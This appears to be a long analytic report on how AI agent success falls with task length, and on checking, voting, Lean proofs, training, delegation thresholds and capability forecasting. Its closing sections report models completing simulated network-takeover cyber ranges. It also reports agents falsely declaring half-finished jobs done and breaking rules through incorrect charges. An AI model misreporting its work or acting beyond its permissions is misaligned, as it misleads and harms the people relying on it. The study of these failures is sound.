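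Experimenters can separate length from difficulty by starting an agent at the hard step, with all the earlier work already done correctly. Suppose an agent succeeds at the database move 10% of the time after completing the first 19 steps itself. If it also succeeds 10% of the time when started at the move, the move itself is too hard for it. If it succeeds 60% of the time when started there, something about the first 19 steps lowered its success rate, such as a mistaken record, a crowded context or a nearly exhausted budget. The experimenter could then correct the record, shorten the context or raise the budget, one at a time, to see which change restores the 60% success rate.

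## Can checking, voting and training remove the drop?

The geometric baseline assumes that the first error is fatal. If something catches errors before later steps build on them, success depends only on the errors that escape. Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability e, and a checker notices a wrong step with probability c and never rejects a right one. The model redoes each rejected step until the checker accepts it. The chance that an accepted step is wrong is then

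e′ = e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

and the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − e′)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and no checker, success falls to 50% at 69 steps. A checker that catches half of the errors moves that point to 138 steps, one that catches 90% moves it to about 690, and one that catches 99% moves it to about 6,900. The 90-to-10 ratio stays at 22 throughout, because the curve is the same one with a smaller error rate. Only a checker that misses nothing removes the drop.

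The frequency of checks also matters. With a perfect checker and the same 1% error rate, an agent checked only at the end of a 1,000-step task passes about 1 attempt in 23,000, so it needs about 23 million steps on average to succeed. If it is checked every ten steps and can return to the last point that passed, it needs about 1,100 steps.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin describe MAKER, a system that checks every step. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In Apple's tests, the accuracy of reasoning models had collapsed by about eight or nine disks.

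MAKER makes a new call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a standard procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with one move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. No call includes the earlier history, which keeps the context from growing and prevents self-conditioning. When Meyerson and colleagues added disks, the error rate per move stayed about the same.

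There is no outside checker. Instead, the system asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, which is the worst case. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, in which the wrong answer wins. The two differ only in the k extra votes, so the first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. Since this holds for every such pair, the chance of a wrong result is

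1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

When p is 99%, the fraction p/(1 − p) is 99, and the formula gives these results:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Moves at 50% success | Success over 1,048,575 moves | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 69 | Almost 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 6,794 | Almost 0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 673,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million | 99% | 4.1 |

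Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote multiplies the reachable length by 99 and adds about one call per move, so the required lead grows only logarithmically with task length. As with retries, voting is efficient only when each call handles a small piece of the task. If each call has to produce many moves, the votes rarely match exactly, and the expected amount of computation rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

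The full run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Its error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000, so a lead of three votes was enough. (By the formula, that lead gives at least a 95% chance of a perfect run if the model gets fewer than about 1 move in 275 wrong.) MAKER completed every move correctly.

The run was expensive. Three votes per move alone required more than 3.1 million calls, and the shortest reply in the first round was 256 tokens, so the total was around 800 million output tokens or more. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that their choice of model still saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer mistakes per move, but the whole job would have cost more at its price. The open model gpt-oss-20B looked even cheaper, but they passed it over because OpenAI's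 service was more dependable over millions of calls.

### Mistakes that several voters share

The formula assumes that votes go wrong independently. To test this, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. That is encouraging, but the true rate of such double errors could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or more than 300 moves in the full puzzle.

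The full run did contain some correlated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves, but this happened on many more when the software accepted long or badly formatted replies. MAKER discards such replies and samples new ones. Its limit is 750 tokens, because the error rate jumped to around 10% beyond about 700. One of these long replies treated moving disk 2 as legal although disk 1 was on top of it, listed three "legal" moves where there should have been one, and then repeated itself until it reached the token limit. Long replies were so rare that discarding them did not change the average error rate much. It mainly reduced the number of moves with several wrong votes.

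One move needed 18 votes. Some replies misread the list of disks on a peg, mistook the bottom disk for the top one, and put disk 13 on a peg where it could not go. When they wrote down the resulting position, some put disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other. The software counted these as different answers, which split the wrong votes. The vote would have been closer if all the mistaken replies had written the same position.

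Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose the model gets a particular step right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of success at that step to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%. One such step is enough to ruin a million-step task. Votes that share the same error may also explain why Sinha and colleagues gained so little from a majority vote in their running-total experiments.

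The largest assumption is that somebody already knows how to divide the task. The prompt supplied the procedure, and every step had the same form. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose ways to split up a multiplication, vote on the proposals, and then vote on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit by five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication still has a single right answer, so votes can match exactly, whereas two good legal arguments or program designs may have hardly a sentence in common.

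### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has something close to the perfect checker in the opening formula. Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics).

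*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports further checks, one of which covered the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on. If each had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unnoticed fatal mistake, the whole proof would have only a 23% chance of being sound. No language model is that accurate without help, but with Lean it doesn't have to be, because a faulty proof fails the check and the model can try again.

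The line count overstates the length of the chain of reasoning, though. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes another large Lean project, in which dozens of Claude agents translated the known proof of the theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days in August 2026. The agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. People occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the statement of the goal.

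Even with a perfect checker, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The attempt that succeeded used a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of all the theorem statements and their dependencies. Agents used the graph to choose what to prove next. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, because a theorem that has passed the check stays proved whatever happens to the agent that proved it.

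Lean also can't determine whether an unproved statement is worth attempting, so an agent could spend days trying to prove a false one. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it began, and caught several false ones early. These reviews had no formal guarantee, but an error in one could only waste effort, because Lean still had to accept the final proof.

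Checkers can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 could mark a bogus proof as correct. The Riemann checks guarded against this by running the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the Riemann hypothesis exactly as Mathlib states it, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement would have passed every other test.

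### When the checker shares the blind spot

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Even the Riemann proof has to be explained to people, and no program can check the explanation. Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the release, this very early draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians have to judge it by reading it, which takes far longer than running a checker.

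Without a formal test, the checker is usually a person or another language model. A model checker may misunderstand the task in the same way as the model that did the work. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, and a tenth of these errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares. Even if the checker catches every other error, 0.1% of steps will have undetected errors, and the success rate will fall below 50% at 693 steps however often the model retries. Shared misunderstandings may partly explain why it is hard to make models reliable on long tasks that require judgment, where they already do worse.

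Retrying also requires that the agent can undo what it did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) follows a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. Those two actions renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. The agent could have repeated the other 96 with little loss, but a later check cannot unsend a message. For tasks like this one, a check just before each irreversible action helps more than many checks elsewhere.

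Failed attempts also lengthen a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that they can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If the scaffold stops the agent after fifty operations, retries use up that limit before the agent finishes, even if they would have fixed every error.

### Fresh contexts and external notes

When a model can't check its work, a scaffold may still prevent mistakes by giving it less to read or a better record of what has happened. For example, dividing Pauli problems into parts let Gemini 2.5 Pro solve longer ones. Serval's reminders of the correct count and the software that tracked Qwen3-235B's allowed steps also helped a great deal, but both relied on records that a program kept without error. Similarly, Prove2Me's graph marks a theorem as proved only after Lean has accepted the proof. Results are worse when the agent has to decide what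 to write down.

Khanal and colleagues compared two scaffolds on their 396 tasks. One gave the agent only the normal history of its actions. The other added a scratchpad, where the agent could save notes with a special tool, and put all its notes into the prompt at every turn. On long tasks, the scratchpad lowered the partial-credit score or made no difference for all ten models. In a trial run with 19 tasks, it lowered the score of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 and that of Qwen3 32B by 0.09, but raised the score of the much weaker Mistral Nemo by 0.05.

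Khanal and colleagues suggest that taking notes uses up steps that the stronger models needed for the task. The notes also count towards a limit of 120,000 input tokens per run, and the scaffold resends them every turn. So the experiment shows that, under tight limits, the benefit of this kind of scratchpad doesn't make up for the steps and tokens it uses. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with higher limits to find out whether the notes themselves mislead agents.

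Other experiments suggest the same thing but don't establish the cause. GPT-4o mini ran its simulated vending machine worse when it had a longer memory. But cutting the history can also hurt performance, as Mittal found when agents saw only the recent part of it and a summary. A fresh context is safe only if it includes everything needed for the next step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the position of the disks and the last move are enough, but in a software project it's often unclear which earlier findings will matter later.

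An agent that runs its own checks can also stop too soon. Chen and colleagues list "declaring a half-finished job done" among the typical failures on long tasks. A checkpoint prevents this only if something other than the agent decides whether the work passes.

### Training on short tasks and long ones

Training could make checks less necessary by lowering the error rate. But rewarding a model for finishing long tasks gives it almost nothing to learn from at first, because it hardly ever finishes one. A model that gets 90% of steps right completes a 10-step task 35% of the time and a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts.

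*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, isolated the effect of length by using tasks with identical rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions they required. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. The model had more chances to go wrong before it reached any reward, and when it did succeed, it was harder to determine which of its many actions had led to the success.

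Letting the agent bundle several steps into a single higher-level action improved training on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation, as did dividing the goal into subgoals. Both changes reduce the number of decisions between rewards. Models trained this way also did better on versions of the tasks longer than those they had seen in training.

Other work supports this explanation. In *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), rewards became scarcer and differed less between better and worse versions of a model as the minimum number of moves in a Sudoku task rose from 5 to 15. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes web agents trained from the start with a fixed limit of 20 steps. At first they learned to go back and click on random links because those actions happened to appear in successful runs. The proposed remedy is to start with short runs and gradually allow longer ones. *h1* (2025)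 proves, for a simplified model, that the number of attempts needed to train directly on long tasks grows exponentially with task length, and that starting with short tasks avoids this. *KLong* (2026) also raises the time limit in stages, for research and coding tasks too long to fit in the model's context.

Training on short tasks doesn't always carry over to longer ones, however. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on correct examples of four-step workflows. Its success rate on four-step workflows rose from 10% to 100%, but it completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none with sixteen steps, so its 90-to-10 ratio was at most 4. In this case, training created a reliability cliff just past the length of the training examples.

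Per-step accuracy explains most of the drop. When the experimenters supplied a correct history, the trained model chose the right action at steps after the fourth 69% of the time in eight-step workflows and 50% of the time in sixteen-step ones. Assuming no mistakes in the first four steps, these rates would give 22% success at eight steps (0.688⁴) and about 1 in 3,700 at sixteen (0.504¹²). Errors compounded as the baseline predicts, but only from the fifth step on, where the steps were unfamiliar to the model. GPT-3 had failed in a similar way on multiplication problems larger than those it was trained on.

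The two findings are compatible. In the ICML study, the rules for choosing an action were the same at every length. In the workflows, results from earlier steps pile up, so a longer task also gives the model more material than it saw in training. Training directly on the longer workflows improved the results.

Training on longer runs can make an agent too persistent. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on recorded runs of different lengths. The agent trained on the longest runs was the most persistent at recovering from errors, but it also persisted when nothing serious was wrong. On one task, it often wrote a working program, noticed a trivial formatting issue, and broke the program while trying to fix it. On another, it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, compared with 5 of 8 for an agent trained on shorter runs,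 though eight attempts are too few to establish a difference in success. It also took nearly twice as many turns.

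## How long a task can be delegated at a required reliability?

Checks, retries and training raise an agent's success rate, but seldom to 100%, so users still have to decide how long a task to delegate. The 50% time horizon is a poor guide, since an agent given only tasks of that length fails half of them. In a post on the limits of its own metric, METR (2026) warns that a time horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean all shorter tasks can be delegated. It adds that where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, a task may be worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

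A user needs to know the horizon at the required success rate, q. To calculate it from a 50% horizon, one must assume how the success rate changes with task length.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Write T for the 50% horizon and t for the longest task with a success rate of at least q. A constant hazard rate gives

t = T · ln(q) / ln(0.5)

METR's logistic curve, which statisticians call log-logistic because it uses the logarithm of time, gives

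t = T · (1/q − 1)^(1/b)

where b is the slope. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2ᵇ. The Weibull curve with shape k gives

t = T · (ln(q) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

Here are the results for a model with a 10-hour 50% horizon. The log-logistic curve has a slope of 0.8. The Weibull curve has a shape of 0.6, the low end of the range of 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for leading models, according to Zhao:

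| Required success | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 38 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 95% | 44 minutes | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes | 31 seconds |

The curves differ by a factor of about 2 at 80% reliability and about 17 at 99%. Ord therefore warns that 99% horizons are probably shorter than the original half-life model implied. Researchers dispute whether risk rises or falls within a task, but the warning holds either way, because a user who delegates many different tasks experiences the average curve, regardless of its cause.

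### Why the data can't settle the 99% horizon

For tasks that take a person two minutes, the constant hazard rate predicts that the model in the table will succeed 99.8% of the time, the log-logistic curve 99.0% and the Weibull curve 97.8%. Over 300 different tasks, they predict about 1, 3 and 7 failures respectively. Even if the log-logistic curve were exactly right, chance alone would produce six or more failures about 9% of the time.

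METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Its whole suite has 228 tasks, which run from about a second to more than 20 hours. The tasks would also need to be nearly free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

Fitting one curve to all task lengths doesn't overcome the shortage, because the 99% point then depends mainly on the chosen formula's shape far from most of the data. In its comparison of curve shapes, METR tried a version of the logistic curve that never rises above 99.5%, prompted by research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. For the model in the table, that ceiling would cut the 80% horizon from 106 minutes to about 103, and the 99% horizon from nearly two minutes to about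 50 seconds.

Some such ceiling seems likely, since models still fail at easy things. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. This isn't a ceiling for single attempts, because getting a question right every time is harder than getting it right once, but it suggests that short, easy tasks carry some risk that has little to do with length.

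Estimates of the 80% horizon are more dependable. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that the estimate varied by a factor of about 2 depending on the choice of curve. When METR also corrected for errors in the human task times, five methods gave 80% horizons between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes. METR warns against relying too heavily on these corrected figures because the size and form of the errors are uncertain.

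### A typical task or a random one

Moss pointed out in February 2026 that an 80% horizon can mean two things. It can be the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a typical task, meaning one of average difficulty for its length, or the length at which the agent succeeds on 80% of randomly drawn tasks of that length. In Moss's model, the two horizons are the same at 50% but differ at 80%, because an unusually hard task can lower the chance of success by up to 80 percentage points, while an unusually easy one can raise it by only 20.

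In Moss's estimates, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Suppose an agent completes every task up to the difficulty of a typical 10-hour task and nothing harder. If difficulty varies as much as Moss estimates and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the agent would succeed on 80% of random tasks that are 2.7 hours long and 99% of those that are 16 minutes long. If every task were typical for its length, the agent's 80% and 99% horizons would both be 10 hours.

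Zhao says the effect moves the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss put that horizon at 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for random ones, while METR had published about 15 minutes. Moss at first took METR's figure to describe typical tasks, which would mean it greatly overstates how long a task can be delegated when the work is mixed.

Thomas Kwa, on METR's staff, disagreed. He replied that METR's figure is closer to the random-task version, because METR fits its curve to every run of every task, so differences in difficulty between tasks already flatten the curve. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong, but doubted that METR's number corresponds cleanly to either definition. The statistician who had questioned Moss's spread had built a similar model, also for random tasks but using only those that people had completed. That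 model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models.

The size of the gap therefore depends on how much of the measured variation is real. If correcting for errors in the human times lowered the factor from 4.7 to 2.2, the agent in the example would have an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of 1 hour 40 minutes. METR's 80% horizons are probably not ten times too long for random tasks from its own suite. But a user who knows which jobs are hard for an agent can keep those and delegate much longer jobs of the easier kind.

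### Four successes out of four

Average success also doesn't show whether an agent can succeed repeatedly at the same task. *The reliability gap*, an October 2026 preprint by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, uses METR's data to calculate a stricter horizon, the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. According to Zhao, this shortened horizons by an average factor of 2.33 in METR's older data release and 2.39 in the newer one. At the newer release's average, a 10-hour horizon would shrink to about 4.2 hours.

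If every task had the same constant hazard rate, the horizon would be a quarter as long. The measured reduction is smaller because repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. This helps a company that repeats one job every day, since an agent that has done the job well several times will probably do it well again.

This is less reassuring for someone with four *different* jobs. To have a 50% chance of completing all four, an agent needs an 84% success rate on each, if the results are independent. On the log-logistic curve above, that limits each job to about 1 hour 15 minutes.

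Pranay Mahendrakar's *Three hazards under one horizon*, another preprint from that month, finds that the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account of failure is right, but every high-reliability forecast does. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months and the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon would reach one hour in about 11 months with a constant hazard rate, 20 months with the log-logistic curve and 27 months with the Weibull curve. These times differ only because the 99% horizons in the table start at different lengths, since the pace of progress is the same in all three cases. Mahendrakar also recommends, as Zhao notes, that when evaluators repeat each task, they publish how success rates vary across tasks as well as the average.

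### Measuring reliability apart from success

A user also needs to know what failures look like and whether anything gives warning of them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They propose twelve measures in four groups:

- *Consistency* covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and consume similar amounts of time and money.
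- *Robustness* is how well success holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- *Predictability* is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- *Safety* combines how often an agent breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, with how much harm results.

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is a task's success rate over repeated runs. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The measure is designed to be separate from ability, so a task that fails every time also scores 1, and an agent that fails every task in every run gets a perfect score.

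Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, dropping the other 24 because of errors in the benchmark. Each model ran every task five times, and further runs used reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed 20% of the time.

Over those two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. The newest models broke rules less often, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

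The results on confidence matter most for delegation. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they state 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But their discrimination, the ability to tell their successes from their failures, improved only on τ-bench and not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. An agent that states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which tasks to check.

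The study is of limited use here because it used only one scaffold per benchmark, relied on a language model to judge safety, and didn't vary task length. GAIA does have three levels of difficulty, and on the harder ones most models' resource use became less predictable and their confidence became a slightly worse guide to whether they were correct.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend demanding more reliability as an agent gets more autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. How much more reliability to demand depends on costs.

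### A rule for setting the threshold

Measure every cost as a multiple of what it would cost a person to do the task. Let a be the cost of running and supervising the agent, r the cost of reviewing its work, d the chance that someone notices a failure in time to prevent harm, and L the cost of a failure that nobody notices. If someone does notice, a person redoes the task at a cost of 1. The expected cost of delegating is then

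a + r + (1 − q)(d + (1 − d)L)

Delegating is cheaper than doing the task by hand when this is below 1, which means that the failure rate must satisfy

1 − q < (1 − a − r) / (d + (1 − d)L)

The rule assumes that people do the task correctly and that reviewers never reject good work. If people also make costly mistakes, the agent doesn't need to be quite so reliable.

The following numbers are illustrative. Running the agent costs 5% of the human cost, reviewing its work costs 20%, and an unnoticed failure costs 20 times as much as the task. Review catches 90% of failures, and without review nobody notices any. The agent is the one from the first table, with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

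| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Required success | 95.3% | 74.1% |
| Longest task, constant hazard | 42 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| Longest task, log-logistic | 14 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Longest task, Weibull | 7 minutes | 2.5 hours |

Review makes much longer tasks worth delegating. It also makes the estimated break-even length, at which delegation saves nothing, less sensitive to the unknown shape of the curve. The longest and shortest estimates differ by a factor of about 6 without review and less than 2 with it. At 90% success, delegating with review would cost 54% as much as doing the work by hand.

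If an unnoticed failure cost 1,000 times as much as the task, the agent would need a 99.3% success rate with the same review, which nobody can currently verify from time-horizon data. Improving the review would help more than slightly improving the agent. If review caught 99% of failures, the required success rate would fall to 95.9%, even if reviewing took half as much effort as doing the task.

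The non-profit Partnership on AI says that how much failure detection an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether they can be reversed, and what tools and permissions it has. In the formula, higher stakes raise L, and narrower permissions can limit it. When an action is irreversible, d should include only the failures that someone catches before the agent acts.

A long report may take disproportionately long to review, and a reader may miss more of its mistakes, so r and d need separate estimates for each task length. Supervision can also take a lot of labour, since agents at OpenAI often needed human help even on the long tasks they completed. METR adds that halving the interventions an agent needs may not halve the labour, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complex.

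### Leaving room for a steep drop

The calculation so far treats the task's length and the agent's horizon as known. Either could easily be off by a factor of two, and the consequences depend on how steeply the success rate falls with task length. If a task chosen for 90% success turns out to be twice as long as expected, the chance of success falls to 81% with a constant hazard rate and to 66% with one that grows in proportion to time, while an agent with a fixed breaking point might fail every time.

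Shortening the permitted task is therefore a safer margin than raising the target success rate. If the hazard rate grows in proportion to time, raising the target from 80% to 90% shortens the permitted task by a factor of only 1.45, and with a sharper cliff it would hardly shorten it at all. Halving the permitted length protects against overestimating it by a factor of two on any declining curve. In the example with review, halving the shortest of the three estimates gives about 1 hour 15 minutes.

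A company can't get the horizon for its own work from a public benchmark, though. Mittal advises measuring reliability on one's own tasks and then budgeting below the geometric estimate, on the grounds that the hazard rate accelerates. That reason is weaker than the advice, which also makes sense if the rate is unknown.

The required success rate determines how large such a trial must be. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds more than 74.1% of the time, a company could give it 50 tasks of the intended length and require at least 43 successes. For 95.3%, it would need about 62 successes without a failure, and for 99.3% about 400. The tasks must come from the work the agent will do, and they must all be different, because repeated runs of one task tend to have the same result and would make the trial look larger than it is.

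## What do these curves mean for forecasts of dangerous capabilities?

A company that delegates work needs to know which tasks an agent completes almost every time. Anyone worried about misuse, or about agents acting outside human control, also needs to know which tasks an agent can complete at all. Many of the worrying tasks are long, such as taking over a company's network or running an AI research project without people.

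People draw two opposite conclusions from the way success falls as tasks get longer. Some conclude that dangerous autonomy is far off, because an agent that can do an hour's work may almost always fail at a month's. Others conclude that a capability can appear soon after tests show almost none, because cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long.

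### How much warning does a curve give?

Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every D months and the success curve keeps its shape. As models improve, the success rate on a task of fixed length rises from 10% to 90% in

D · log₂(R) months

where R is the 90-to-10 ratio. The table uses a doubling time of four months, roughly the recent pace on METR's software tasks.

| Curve | R | From 1% to 50% | From 10% to 90% |
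|---|---|---|---|
| Odds halve with each doubling of length | 81 | 27 months | 25 months |
| Constant hazard rate | 22 | 11 months | 18 months |
| Hazard rate grows in proportion to length | 4.7 | 5 months | 9 months |

The steepness of the curve doesn't affect the date when success reaches 50%. For a task ten times as long as today's horizon, that date is 13 months away on all three curves. But today's model would complete the task 9% of the time on the first curve, 0.1% on the second and practically never on the third. When the curve is steep, success stays near zero until shortly before that date, so a score near zero is poor evidence that a capability is far off.

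METR's pooled results look most like the first row, which would give forecasters about two years' notice. But the results mix many kinds of task, and the curve for a single kind, such as one sort of attack, may be much steeper.

The doubling time can change too, and Moss found that several growth curves fit METR's data equally well. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March she had raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. Of 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Someone worried about misuse would care about all 14 tasks, not just the four that matter to someone delegating work.

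Cotra also doubts that length will remain a barrier. Several people can usefully share a month-long project, unlike an hour of debugging, and nearly every project that takes years consists of smaller pieces. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

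### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published results for long attacks on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. The later results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

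| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |

The average number of steps rose by about a third between the first two rows, while full completion seemed to appear from nowhere. The geometric baseline predicts something similar. If a model gets past each step with probability p and stops at the first one it can't pass, it completes an average of

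p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

steps. An average of 16 implies a p of 95.3%, and an average of 22 implies 97.6%. At those rates, Opus 4.6 would finish 22% of its runs and Mythos Preview 46%.

A model with a true completion rate of 22% would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time, and three successes in ten is unremarkable for a model with a rate of 46%. Even if both models had the same completion rate, all three successes would have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. A steady improvement could therefore explain these results. The calculation is rough because the real steps differ in difficulty and some runs may have ended only because they ran out of tokens.

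The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-computing part. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, so a later version of a model can have a capability that an evaluation didn't find in an earlier one.

### From no successes to all of them

A much sharper change came in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security and no route that its designers had left open on purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post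 titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, found a smaller difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of problems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on scenarios that require a complete attack rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra. On separate challenges against real software and hardware, average success rose from 14% to 63% on those labelled easy and from 17% to 39% on those labelled hard. Neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty class.

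Under the baseline, going from 27% to 59% means the model can handle tasks about 2.5 times as long. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs on Zero Energy, which suggests a true success rate of at least 76%. If the gain there had also been 2.5-fold, GPT-5.6 Sol should have succeeded about half the time or more. Either the newer model improved more on this network, or success on a single target changes more steeply than the baseline predicts. An average over many targets can rise smoothly even if success on each one jumps.

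Zero Energy is still easier than many real networks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the network was small, had no real users, and had automated protection but no people or AI responding to alerts. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended.

### Larger budgets reach longer tasks

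These results also depend on how many tokens the evaluator allows. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...*, which covers a later AISI study, no model AISI tested had solved The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Across 211 METR software tasks and 78 AISI cyber tasks, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour.

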